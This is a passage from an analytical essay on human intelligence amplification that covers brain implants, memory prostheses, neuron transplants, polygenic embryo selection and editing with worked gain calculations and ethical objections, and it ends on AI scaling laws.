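Musk expects implants to exceed the old records by orders of magnitude. There is evidence that the electrodes could carry more information. *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the Paradromics device in animals. It also estimates about 10 bits a second for electrodes on the brain's surface and 1 for devices in blood vessels. Paradromics makes the device and designed the test, so its estimates for rivals need outside checking.

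The test measures how well a computer can tell from an animal's brain activity which sounds the animal heard. That shows how much information the electrodes can pick up, but not how fast a person can decide what to do. If Zheng and Meister are right that people make deliberate choices at around 10 bits a second, most of the capacity of an implant that can carry 200 bits a second would go unused.

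*SRG 4*, another reading guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, summarises his similar view that implants carry serious health risks, that the body already has good ways of getting information in and out, and that the brain is probably limited by something other than how fast it receives or sends information. The eye, for instance, sends the brain millions of bits a second, so an implant that delivered text straight to the cortex wouldn't obviously be better than reading from a screen.

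A participant in Neuralink's speech trial can now think "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an AI agent carries it out on his computer. According to a later Tesla Mag article, the company presents this as an early example of what a faster link would allow. It is a great gain for a man who can't speak, but people who can speak could already give the same instruction to a phone.

### Writing to the brain, and the memory prosthesis

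Implants can also send signals to the brain. A pulse of current from an electrode makes nearby neurons fire, usually many at once and in a pattern the brain would never produce. Such crude signals can still be useful if the brain has time to learn to interpret them. A cochlear implant replaces the thousands of sound-detecting cells of the inner ear with at most a couple of dozen electrodes. Over a million people have received one, and many learn to follow a conversation.

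Cochlear implants work partly because engineers know what the missing signal should represent. Nobody knows this for memory, but Hampson and colleagues found a way around the problem in 2018. They worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories. Doctors had implanted the electrodes to locate the source of the patients' seizures.

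The patients looked at a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. Meanwhile the researchers recorded neurons in a part of the hippocampus called CA3 and in the neighbouring part it sends signals to, CA1. From the trials in which the patient remembered correctly, they fitted a mathematical model that used CA3 activity to predict when CA1 neurons would fire. Then, as the patient looked at a new picture, the device stimulated CA1 with the pattern the model predicted for successful remembering. Short-term memory for the pictures improved by 37 per cent, and longer-term memory, tested separately, improved by 35 per cent.

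In a study published in 2024, the same group tried a simpler version in 14 epilepsy patients. They used one fixed pattern of stimulation for each category of picture, such as animals or buildings, instead of calculating the pattern from moment to moment. The stimulation made a noticeable difference in about 22 per cent of cases, and in nearly 40 per cent when people with impaired memory received it on both sides of the brain.

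In 2018, Ezzyat and colleagues tried a different approach in 25 epilepsy patients. A computer learned to recognise the brain activity that usually came before a patient forgot a word, and stimulated the side of the brain only when it detected that activity. Recall improved by about 15 per cent.

These are the best results for any implant that acts on thinking itself. But epilepsy often damages the hippocampus, and the devices helped patients by raising their performance at bad moments closer to its level at good ones. Hampson's model copies only the brain's own successful activity, so it could make good encoding more reliable but not better than the patient's best. No ethics committee is likely to approve brain surgery on healthy volunteers to find out whether they would benefit too.

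### Too few connections and no code

Benson-Tilsen objects that current implants have too few connections for strong amplification. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen puts the number at fewer than 10⁴ and guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would probably need more than 10⁶, which is about the number of fibres in one optic nerve.

How long that would take depends on which trend continues. Stevenson and Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, going from 1,024 electrodes to a million would take ten doublings, or about 70 years. Companies may be moving faster. Neuralink's next implant should have three times the capability of the present one, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability, Teases Blindsight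 Augment* (2026). If the number of electrodes tripled every three years, it would pass a million in about 19 years.

Benson-Tilsen adds that electrodes currently kill more neurons than they record. The loss could still be a small share of the brain. If a million electrodes killed ten neurons each, the cortex would lose ten million of its 16 billion, about as many as a healthy adult may lose to ageing in four months. But the damage would be concentrated around the electrodes, where it would destroy the neurons the implant needs to reach. Every insertion also risks tearing a blood vessel.

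The second objection is harder to answer. Even with a million perfect connections, nobody knows how to write code whose output would help a brain think. The designers of a cursor decoder know the right answer because they can see the square the participant is trying to reach. The designers of a chip that exchanged signals with the frontal cortex of someone trying to prove a theorem would have no recording of a better thought to use as a target. Even if the chip had a very fast processor, they would have to decide what it should calculate and which neurons should receive the result.

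A chip added to the brain would do nothing without better software. The growth of hominid brains was evidence against the strict claim that better hardware always needs better software to be useful, but the claim holds for a chip. Extra cortex comes with inborn rules for wiring itself into the rest of the brain and learning from experience, whereas a chip has only the rules its programmers supply.

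Machine learning might find the code without anyone having to understand it. The chip could try different signals and keep those that helped its owner solve problems. But the feedback would be very slow. Someone who attempts one puzzle a minute, eight hours a day, produces at most one bit of feedback per puzzle, or about 175,000 bits a year. A chip with a million connections has at least a million settings to adjust, so supplying even one bit for each would take nearly six years.

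Combining data from many users might shorten this. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes how the company reused one participant's cursor decoder for another, leaving 99 per cent of it unchanged. It outperformed the second participant's existing decoder. Motor cortex activity is evidently similar enough between people for this to work, but it is unknown whether the same is true of the activity behind abstract thought.

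### Reaching more neurons without surgery

Several companies hope to reach far more neurons without putting electrodes in the brain. The best funded is Merge Labs, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, founded with five others. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) reports that the company launched in January with $252 million, some of it from OpenAI. Merge Labs plans to connect with neurons through molecules and to send and receive information by ultrasound, which passes through tissue more easily than light.

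Another founder, Mikhail Shapiro, has spent years working on one suitable kind of molecule, a tiny protein shell filled with gas. The shells reflect sound strongly, so a cell that makes them shows up on an ultrasound scan. If neurons could make them in response to activity, a scanner might follow a great many neurons at once. But the neurons would first need the gene for the protein, so a person who avoided surgery this way could still need gene therapy.

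Ultrasound can also read the brain in a simpler way, without any new molecules, by detecting changes in blood flow. Several groups have used this method to work out which way a monkey was about to move its eyes or hand. But blood flow lags neural activity by a second or two and reflects the combined activity of thousands of neurons. Bridge Neurotech, a start-up working on ultrasound without surgery, raised $13.5 million in October (Constantin, 2026, *‘The pieces are finally in place’*). A third company, Subsense, is developing nanoparticles that people would inhale through the nose. The futurist Ray Kurzweil became an adviser to the company in September (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*).

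Their backers argue that few healthy people will ever agree to have their skulls opened, so a device for everyone has to work from outside the skull. They also argue that a method that doesn't damage tissue can cover much more of the brain, and they expect AI to supply the missing code. Merge Labs wants to combine biological and artificial intelligence through a high-bandwidth link. Altman wrote in 2017 that the merge had already begun with phones and search engines. Vance's *The Merge* describes the hoped-for end point as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one.

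If the physics works out, this is a serious answer to the first objection, but it only partly answers the second. An AI system can already do useful thinking and show its owner the result on a screen. To improve on a screen, it would have to deliver that thinking in a form the neurons could build on, and nobody knows what form that is. Merge Labs itself is planning in decades rather than years, which seems reasonable given how much remains to be discovered.

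### Connecting brains to brains

Benson-Tilsen prefers to leave out the code. If electrodes in one piece of neural tissue drive electrodes in another, the neurons at both ends can exchange signals as they normally do and learn to make use of each other. Engineers would build the connection, and the neurons would rely on an ability to learn that has already evolved.

The connection could join distant parts of a single brain. White matter makes up around a tenth of a rodent's brain but nearly half of ours. It takes up space and uses energy, so it wouldn't have evolved to be so large without some benefit. Metal wires and optical fibres carry signals much faster than axons and take up less room, so Benson-Tilsen proposes adding millions of artificial long-distance links.

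Evidence from surgery is less encouraging. The two halves of the brain communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of around 200 million axons. Surgeons have sometimes cut it to control severe epilepsy, and the patients' IQ scores have usually changed little, although careful tests reveal odd failures to combine information from the two halves. If losing 200 million connections changes IQ scores so little, adding one million may not help much. The comparison is imperfect, because these patients' brains had already adapted to years of illness, and a link between the right two areas might matter more than its size suggests.

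Two people's brains could also be connected to each other. Benson-Tilsen thinks this might need about a hundredth as many electrodes, because it only has to improve on speech, which is slow and leaves out whatever a person can't put into words. Experiments so far have been extremely simple. In 2019, researchers at the University of Washington linked three people in a game like Tetris. Two of them could see where a falling block had to go, and scalp electrodes picked up their decisions about whether to turn it. A magnetic pulse then conveyed each decision to the third person, who couldn't see the target, as a flash of light or no flash. Five groups of three handled the block correctly 81 per cent of the time. Each message carried one bit and took longer to send than saying it aloud would have.

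A far richer connection occurred naturally in a pair of Canadian twins, born in 2006 and joined at the head, whose brains are linked by a bridge of tissue. Their family reports that one can sense what the other sees or touches, which suggests that brains can learn to use each other's signals if they grow up together. Nobody has reported that the connection made either twin unusually clever, and adults would be connecting brains that had already developed separately.

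Electrical links also lose some of the signals that neurons exchange. At a natural synapse, the receiving cell sends back chemical signals that affect how the connection changes with use. A wire between two electrodes carries only spikes, so if learning depends on those return signals, the two tissues may never learn to work together properly.

### Adding neurons

Transplanted neurons would form natural synapses and need no electrodes. Benson-Tilsen imagines growing at least 10⁸ of them in a laboratory and putting them into an adult's brain. That is about 0.6 per cent of the number in the cortex. The studies of human brain volume suggest a gain of at most 3.6 IQ points for a brain about a tenth larger, so if the relationship is linear, 0.6 per cent more would add roughly 0.2 of a point. A tenth more cortex would take 1.6 billion neurons and fill about 50 cubic centimetres. Surgeons usually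 remove a blood clot inside the skull once it exceeds 30 cubic centimetres, though tissue that grew slowly would give the brain more time to make room.

Human trials have shown that transplanted neurons can survive. Parkinson's disease kills neurons that make dopamine, and in 2025 Sawamoto and colleagues reported injecting seven patients with replacements grown from stem cells. The new cells produced dopamine and formed no tumours. Of the six patients whose movement was assessed, four improved when off their medication. An American trial with twelve patients, published at the same time, also found the treatment safe. The company Neurona Therapeutics has transplanted neurons that reduce the activity of nearby cells into people with epilepsy, and reported that seizures fell by more than 90 per cent in its first two patients.

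All these cells have fairly simple jobs. A dopamine neuron helps if it releases dopamine in roughly the right place, and a calming neuron can act on whatever is nearby. A neuron that contributed to reasoning would need the right inputs from distant regions and the right targets for its output, but long axons regrow poorly in an adult brain.

Animal experiments show more detailed wiring between graft and host. In 2022, Revah and colleagues put human cortical organoids, pea-sized balls of tissue grown from stem cells, into the brains of newborn rats. The tissue grew to fill about a third of one hemisphere, and some of its neurons responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. The researchers then trained the rats to lick for water when light activated the human neurons, which showed that the graft could influence behaviour. The rats didn't become cleverer. They were also only days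 old at the transplant, when their brains were still forming connections. The mice that learned faster after receiving human glia had also received them as newborns.

Adult brains accept new neurons more readily than one might expect, if the new neurons replace lost ones. In 2016, Falkner and colleagues killed some of the neurons in the visual cortex of adult mice and replaced them with cells from mouse embryos. Within two months, the new neurons were receiving signals from much the same regions as the old ones had, and responded to lines at particular angles, as visual neurons normally do. In 2023, Jgamadze and colleagues put human organoids into the damaged visual cortex of adult rats, and after three months some of the organoids' neurons responded to flashes of light.

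The biologist Jean Hébert wants to use this ability to replace an ageing cortex piece by piece, slowly enough for the remaining old tissue to pass on its functions before it is replaced too. Slow-growing tumours give the idea some support, because language can shift away from the area a tumour is invading. ARPA-H, an American government agency that funds medical research, hired him in 2024 to develop the idea.

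Replacing dead neurons is still different from adding neurons to a healthy brain. In both adult experiments, the new neurons moved into places where old ones had died and took over connections that the surviving neurons were ready to make. A healthy adult brain has no such vacant places, and to create them a surgeon would have to destroy working tissue, along with whatever the patient had learned with it.

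## How far could genetic selection and editing go?

Genetic selection and editing avoid the problem of fitting new parts into a finished brain, because the regions of a developing brain adjust to one another as they form. Selection and editing also don't require a theory of intelligence. Researchers can look for genetic variants that are more common in people with high test scores, then choose or make embryos with more of them, without knowing what the variants do.

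### How a polygenic score works

The genomes of any two people differ at several million places, mostly by a single letter of DNA, such as a T instead of a C. In a genome-wide association study, researchers read these letters in hundreds of thousands of people and check, one place at a time, whether people with more copies of one letter tend to do better on a test. Nearly all the effects are far smaller than one IQ point.

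A polygenic score adds them up. Each person has zero, one or two copies of a variant, so

score = sum of (number of copies × estimated effect of one copy).

If each T at one place in the genome goes with 0.2 extra IQ points, and each G at another place goes with 0.1 fewer, someone with two Ts and one G gets 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 points from those two places. A computer repeats this for the rest of the genome.

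A polygenic score's accuracy is usually measured by the share of the variance in a trait that it explains, which is the square of the correlation between the score and the trait. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores explain up to 11 per cent of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. Herasight, a company that screens embryos, reports 16.4 per cent for its own score in *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*.

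These figures can be misleading because parents provide both genes and a home. If a variant happens to be common in families with many books, it will seem to raise IQ even if the books cause the whole effect. A geneticist argues in Truthout's *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics* that this almost certainly inflates the scores' predictive power. Comparing siblings removes most of the problem, as it did in the studies of brain size. A couple's embryos are also siblings, so the scores' accuracy between siblings is what matters when choosing among them.

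### The gain from choosing one embryo

When a couple chooses the highest-scoring of *n* embryos, the expected gain over a random embryo is

gain = *E*(*n*) × *r* × *s*.

*E*(*n*) is the average distance, in SDs, of the largest of *n* draws from a bell curve above the mean, which is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. Among siblings, *r* is the correlation between the score and the trait, and *s* is the SD of the trait. Siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, so half the variance in IQ remains between children of the same parents, and *s* is 15 × √0.5 = 10.6 points.

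Nucleus Genomics, a New York company that Kian Sadeghi founded in 2021, launched a new intelligence score in September 2026 as part of a set of models called Vitruvian. It doesn't change any DNA. It ranks the embryos that a couple's fertility treatment has already produced. Freedom Bunker reports that Nucleus trained the score on data from about 500,000 people, tested it on about 40,000 British siblings, and found that it explained about 19 per cent of the variance between them, after correcting for the unreliability of the test. The correlation is therefore √0.19 = 0.436, and the gains are

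ten embryos: 1.54 × 0.436 × 10.6 = 7.1 IQ points

five embryos: 1.16 × 0.436 × 10.6 = 5.4 IQ points.

Sadeghi announced that the model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". The company's precise figure, 14.3, is the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who don't buy the test get what amounts to a random embryo, so the fair comparison is between the highest-scoring embryo and the average. That difference is about half the gap, because the lowest should be about as far below the average as the highest is above it. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company's own method gives a gain of about 7.2 points.

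Even 5 points from five embryos is about double an earlier estimate. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) expected the top-scoring embryo to be about 2.5 IQ points above the average. For five embryos, the formula gives that gain if the polygenic score explains only about 4 per cent of the variance between siblings. The newer estimate is higher almost entirely because polygenic scores have improved.

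Improving the scores in this way can't add much more. Nucleus says its score already captures about 62 per cent of the variance due to common genetic variants. If the same share holds between siblings, a perfect score for those variants would multiply the gain by 1/√0.62, or 1.27.

| Embryos | Expected maximum, in SDs | Gain with Nucleus's score | Gain with a perfect score for common variants |
|---|---|---|---|
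| 2 | 0.56 | 2.6 points | 3.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.4 points | 6.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.6 points | 14.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 15.0 points | 19.0 points |

*Embryo selection*, an analysis by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, reached the same ceiling of 9 points for the best of ten embryos, but based it on estimates of how much of the variation in intelligence common variants could ever explain. Rare variants could raise the ceiling, but researchers would need to study far more people to measure their effects.

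Each extra embryo helps less than the one before. Going from ten to a hundred adds 4.5 points. A typical cycle of treatment produces about five viable embryos, so to get hundreds, clinics would need to make eggs from stem cells, which researchers have done in mice but not in people. Some embryos also fail to implant, so if half of a couple's ten embryos could never have become a baby, the couple was choosing among five.

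### Objections to embryo screening

On 11 September 2026, a week before the Vitruvian launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog, the National Advertising Division, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the watchdog found the company's marketing had overstated accuracy for disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour. The watchdog also held that Nucleus hadn't shown it could pick out the embryo with the highest IQ in a group. Nucleus said that the conclusions "cannot be reconciled" and that it would appeal.

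The company's own figures support the watchdog on this point. With a correlation of 0.436, the score would rank two embryos correctly about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With ten embryos, the highest-scoring one would be the most intelligent only about a quarter of the time, and would have about the same chance of ending up below the average of its potential siblings. These odds are consistent with an average gain of 7 points, but to advertise that the test can find the smartest embryo is to claim much more than that.

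In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev simulated 100,000 families and found that selecting among ten embryos gained about 6 IQ points. He compared this with the typical 8-point difference between one person's scores when they take a test twice in 30 days. One family would therefore struggle to notice the gain. The comparison matters less for selection across a whole population, because measurement errors average out over many children while a real gain remains.

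In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called polygenic screening a "nascent and unproven technology" that clinics shouldn't use yet. According to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026), the society would allow it only in research with ethical oversight, and does not consider selecting for height, looks or IQ part of reproductive medicine. In CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, Sadeghi responds that Nucleus provides predictions, not guarantees, and that parents should have as much genetic information as possible. The bioethicist Jim Tabery told CBS News that the science "just isn't there".

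Tabery's judgement seems too sweeping when applied to the average gain, because Nucleus's rival Herasight has reached almost the same figure. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that Herasight attacked Nucleus's earlier predictions as misleading and unreliable, so it had no reason to support its competitor's claim. The abstract of a Herasight paper, in Marginal Revolution's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, gives a within-family correlation of about 0.45 between the genetic predictor and cognitive ability, or about 20 per cent of the variance. But both companies sell such tests, and both relied on data from volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Nobody has yet followed children born after this kind of selection to see how they do.

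The score predicts results on the UK Biobank's two-minute reasoning test, the test Nave and colleagues used in their study of brain size. It also works less well for some families. Herasight found that its score kept 66 per cent of its effect among African Americans, which would reduce a gain of 7.1 points to about 4.7.

Britain limits embryo screening to fatal or very serious conditions, while the United States has no such limit (To Vima, *Μωρά «κατά παραγγελία»*, 2025). In *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (2026), Martschenko and Trejo describe the technology as dangerously underregulated and call for regulation.

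### Repeating the selection

Larger gains would require selecting more than once. In *iterated embryo selection*, technicians would take stem cells from high-scoring embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and select again. Each round would take months, whereas a human generation takes about 25 years. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos might raise IQ by as much as 65 points, and ten rounds by as much as 130, with diminishing returns. They assumed scores much more accurate than any available at the time.

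Benson-Tilsen proposes a similar method that doesn't make an embryo at each step. Meiosis is the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and it shuffles a person's two sets of chromosomes into one. If cells in a dish could go through meiosis, technicians could pick the best of the resulting cells, fuse them in pairs and repeat. Nobody can yet do this with human cells.

*Chromosome selection* avoids repetition by choosing each chromosome separately. A person has 46 chromosomes, 23 from each parent. Suppose they all matter equally and technicians could choose the best of ten versions of each. If the score's SD among a couple's embryos is 1, each chromosome contributes an SD of 1/√46, or 0.147. Choosing the best of ten adds 1.54 × 0.147 = 0.227, and doing so for all 46 adds 10.4. Choosing among ten whole embryos adds only 1.54, because the best embryo still contains many mediocre chromosomes.

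With Nucleus's score, 10.4 SDs would correspond to about 48 IQ points. But reading a chromosome's DNA normally destroys the cell it came from. Technicians would have to work out what each chromosome contains without reading it directly, then move 46 of them intact into one cell.

### Would ten standard deviations of selection work?

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* estimates what 10 SDs of selection would achieve. Benson-Tilsen cites an existing score that explains more than 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, which means a correlation of more than 1/3. Ten SDs on the score should then yield more than

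10 × 1/3 = 3.3 SDs of IQ, or 50 points.

(These are SDs of the whole population's scores, which are √2 times larger than those among one couple's embryos, so the 10.4 SDs from chromosome selection would count as about 7.4.)

With average donors, the average child would have an IQ of 150, well short of Benson-Tilsen's goal of many people 7 SDs above the mean. The children would vary, because the score leaves most of the variance unexplained. If their IQs follow a bell curve, about one in 20,000 would reach 7 SDs. More able donors would raise the starting point, and a score as good as Herasight's would increase the gain to about 61 points.

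All these figures assume that the effects of variants continue to add up far beyond the observed range. Counting the variants makes this assumption more plausible. If there were 10,000 variants, each with the same small effect and each equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, the average person would have 10,000 favourable copies out of 20,000, because everyone has two copies of each. The SD would be about 71, so someone 10 SDs above the mean would have about 10,710 favourable copies, or 54 per cent instead of 50. Each of these variants already exists in millions of healthy people, and only the combination would be new.

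Farm animals also show that selection can go far beyond the original range. In 2014, Zuidhof and colleagues raised a 1957 strain of meat chicken and a 2005 strain on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 2005 birds weighed more than four times as much as the 1957 birds. But fast-growing chickens are prone to lameness and heart failure, and farmers can slaughter them before some of these problems matter. Weight is also an imperfect comparison for intelligence, because a brain has many parts that must work together.

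A variant that raises intelligence may affect other traits too, which geneticists call *pleiotropy*. A press release from AFHU, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's American fundraising body, mentions a weak link between genes for high IQ and anorexia, and MeteoWeb describes research connecting selection for educational success with bipolar disorder. Herasight looked for such effects within families and found no substantial harm, and that people with higher scores had less heart and metabolic disease.

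Herasight's result is reassuring about choosing one embryo from ten, but a side effect too small to detect there could matter after 10 SDs of selection. Suppose a disease affects 1 per cent of people, and the intelligence score correlates at only 0.05 with the underlying risk. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise the rate to about 1.2 per cent, and selecting for 10 SDs would raise it to about 3.4 per cent. Technicians could select against the disease at the same time, as Benson-Tilsen recommends, but only if they had a good score for it, which they wouldn't have for a harm that nobody had thought to measure.

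Selecting on the score may also favour the wrong traits. A variant that helps people answer quickly, sit still or enjoy tests would raise the score. Benson-Tilsen calls IQ a very imperfect but sufficient proxy for the ability to solve problems. That may be true among people alive now, but selection this strong would magnify any difference between IQ and that ability.

Benson-Tilsen thinks the main obstacle is *epigenetic*, meaning that it involves the chemical marks on DNA that help determine which genes are active. Eggs and sperm have special patterns of these marks. For certain genes, the marks determine whether an embryo uses only its mother's copy or only its father's. A cell that has spent months in a dish may have the right DNA but the wrong marks, and could produce a very sick child. When Hikabe and colleagues made mouse eggs entirely in the laboratory in 2016, only about 3.5 per cent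 of the resulting embryos became pups. Chromosomes taken directly from natural eggs and sperm would already have the right marks, which is the best argument for chromosome selection. Without chromosome selection, the estimate of 50 points depends on a step that nobody knows how to perform safely in people.

### Editing embryos

Editing would change individual DNA letters. It could give an embryo variants that neither parent has, but it requires more knowledge than selection does. People inherit DNA in long blocks, so a letter with no effect on IQ can predict IQ if it is usually inherited with a letter that does affect it. A selected embryo gets the whole block, so selection works without knowing which letter is responsible, but editing only the letter with no effect would not change IQ.

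The number of edits is also a problem. If each successful edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 50 points would take 250 edits. Even if each edit had only a 1 per cent chance of causing serious damage, an embryo would have about an 8 per cent chance of avoiding serious damage. Technicians could instead edit stem cells in small batches and discard the damaged ones, but they would then have to turn an edited cell into an embryo with the correct epigenetic marks.

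Current experiments change only a few letters of DNA. A team at Columbia University led by Dieter Egli edited three disease-related genes in early human embryos, without starting any pregnancies. Simplify's *Nucleus Genomics*, a company profile that reprints a June 2026 article about the work, explains that the team used base editing, which changes one letter without cutting both strands of DNA. The older CRISPR method cuts both strands, which has sometimes destroyed a whole chromosome in human embryos. Egli's team found no widespread damage, but many embryos became *mosaics*, with the edit in some cells but not others. In some embryos, the edited cells stopped dividing. Egli said that doctors clearly can't use the method yet.

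Companies are still interested. Nucleus plans to pay for more of Egli's research. Two other American companies, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced in 2025 that they would work on embryo editing, and both presented it as a way to prevent inherited disease.

Nobody has yet legally tested even one embryo edit in a pregnancy, let alone hundreds. Most countries with a law on the subject forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 countries prohibited it and none expressly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has repeatedly barred the Food and Drug Administration since 2015 from considering applications for clinical trials that would involve such pregnancies. The only people known to have been born with edited genomes are three girls in China, whose embryos He Jiankui edited to try to protect them from HIV. He announced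 the first births in 2018 and later went to prison for three years.

### Editing an adult's brain

Adults can consent to having their own brain cells edited, and the changes wouldn't pass to their children. But many of the variants that affect intelligence probably act while the brain is developing. Giving an adult a variant that guides axons to their targets in the womb would come too late, because those axons have already grown into place.

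Benson-Tilsen adds that learning windows have closed by adulthood, that some cells would never receive the edits, and that the editing tools damage DNA. The article gives 2 or 3 SDs, or 30 to 45 IQ points, as an optimistic upper limit on the gain. That does seem optimistic. Suppose a set of edits would add 50 points in an embryo, 40 per cent of the effect comes from genes still active in adults, and half the relevant cells receive the edits. If the benefit is proportional to both fractions, the adult gains 10 points.

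The difficulty of getting an editor into the brain may further limit what editing can achieve. In 2025, American doctors used base editing to treat a baby with a dangerous inherited disease, but they only had to reach the liver, where the particles that carry the editor naturally collect. The blood-brain barrier keeps most such particles out of the brain, and the editor would have to reach billions of neurons spread across the cortex.

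One experiment in mice suggests that adulthood isn't always too late for a genetic change to improve brain function. The mice had an inactive version of *Mecp2*, a gene whose failure causes Rett syndrome, a severe disorder of brain development in people. Guy and colleagues reported in 2007 that switching the gene back on in adult mice reversed many of their symptoms. Evidently the brain had developed well enough to work once it had the missing protein. But restoring one essential gene in a sick animal is much easier than slightly adjusting hundreds of genes in a healthy person.

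### Do genes change hardware or software?

In 2018, James Lee and colleagues compared the genomes of 1.1 million people with their years of schooling. The variants they found pointed to genes involved in brain development and in communication between neurons. These genes could affect both a mind's hardware and its inborn software. A change to a synapse might make signals more reliable or alter the rule by which experience strengthens connections. Brain size explains only part of the effect, since many of the variants linked to a higher IQ aren't linked to a larger brain.

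Genes can also indirectly change what a person learns. A child who finds reading slightly easier or more enjoyable reads more, and by 15 may know far more than a sibling with the same books at home. In a sibling comparison, this advantage counts as an effect of genes, although the child acquired much of it through practice. If this happens, a selected child who grew up without schools and libraries would miss part of the predicted gain.

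This makes genetic selection an especially good answer to the objection that better hardware needs better software. A designer who enlarges the cortex has to guess what else must change. Selection favours whatever combination of size, chemistry, learning rules and interests already goes with high ability in people, so it can improve several of them together. But it can only rearrange existing human differences. If Yudkowsky is right that people share nearly all their complex mental machinery, selection could tune that machinery much better than chance has, but it couldn't add a new faculty. It might produce a person who is better at mathematics than anyone alive but still follows one line of thought at a time.

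### Consent, inequality and eugenics

Benson-Tilsen lists the baby's inability to consent as a drawback of changing genes before birth, and replies that the people making the baby could also choose genes for exceptional health and sanity. Nobody consents to their own genes, and parents already make choices that shape a child's whole life. With selection alone, this particular child wouldn't exist if the parents had chosen differently, so it is hard to say that the choice harmed the child. That argument is much weaker for editing, because the same embryo could have grown up without the change. Descendants who had no say in the editing might also inherit its mistakes.

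Cost makes unequal access likely. Nucleus was charging $8,999 to analyse up to 20 embryos in late 2025, according to To Vima, and fertility treatment can cost more than that. A gain of 7 IQ points would have a larger effect at the top of the range, where it would more than triple the share of children with an IQ of 145 or higher. Steve Hsu, a co-founder of the screening company Genomic Prediction, similarly suggested that parents would want a test that tripled their child's chance of getting into MIT. If only rich families bought embryo screening, their children would take a growing share of the places that depend on exceptional scores.

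Public funding could reduce the gap in access, and prices may fall as they have for DNA sequencing. Neither would make the scores more accurate for families of non-European descent. That would require data from many more people of similar ancestry, which would take years to collect.

The behavioural geneticist Eric Turkheimer has called Nucleus and its competitors "new eugenics companies", as Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies* reports. Sadeghi rejects the comparison and says the aim is to reduce the risk of disease. He has also compared choosing an embryo to choosing a tall or highly educated partner.

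The twentieth-century eugenics movement relied on force. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many because officials judged them unintelligent. Parents who choose among their own embryos aren't forcing anyone, which is an important difference. But critics also object to ranking lives by a biological standard. The geneticist writing in Truthout warns that screening devalues disabled people, and Tabery told CBS News that a person can live perfectly well with slightly below-average intelligence. Even a voluntary service can create pressure. If most families used it, parents who declined might be blamed for a child's difficulties, and schools or employers might treat ordinary ability as a fault that someone should have prevented.

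## Does progress in AI show that scale is enough?

AI researchers routinely make a language model larger while keeping everything else the same, which no surgeon or geneticist can do with a person's brain. A language model is a network of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called parameters. It learns by predicting the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Its designers choose the number of parameters, the amount of text and the learning algorithm. They can change one of these, retrain the model from scratch and measure the difference.

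The computing power used in training depends largely on the size of the model and the amount of text, since training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Size and computing power correspond roughly to a mind's hardware, the algorithm to its inborn software, and the text to the experience from which it acquires learned software.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into their programs, made some early progress, and then lost to general methods that made better use of cheaper computing. In chess, for example, many researchers wanted programs to reason about positions as masters do, but the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied mainly on searching enormous numbers of moves. Sutton gave similar examples from Go,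 speech recognition and computer vision.

The following year OpenAI released GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 but nearly the same design. It could often do a new task, such as translating a sentence, after seeing a few examples. Gwern Branwen took this as support for the *scaling hypothesis*, which says that once researchers have an architecture that scales well, training larger networks on more data will be enough to produce increasingly sophisticated behaviour.

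Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, applies Sutton's phrase to robotics, where OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41 per cent on a benchmark whose previous record was 20 per cent.

Sutton and Gwern both leave room for algorithms to matter. Sutton recommended search and learning, which are both kinds of software, and Gwern's scaling hypothesis applies only after somebody has found the right architecture. Both favored software that keeps improving as hardware grows, which is compatible with the mild claim that hardware and software are complementary.

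### How loss falls with size and data

Researchers measure a language model's errors by its *loss*, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a *perplexity* of e², or about 7.4, which means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI recently published the perplexity of its models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress.

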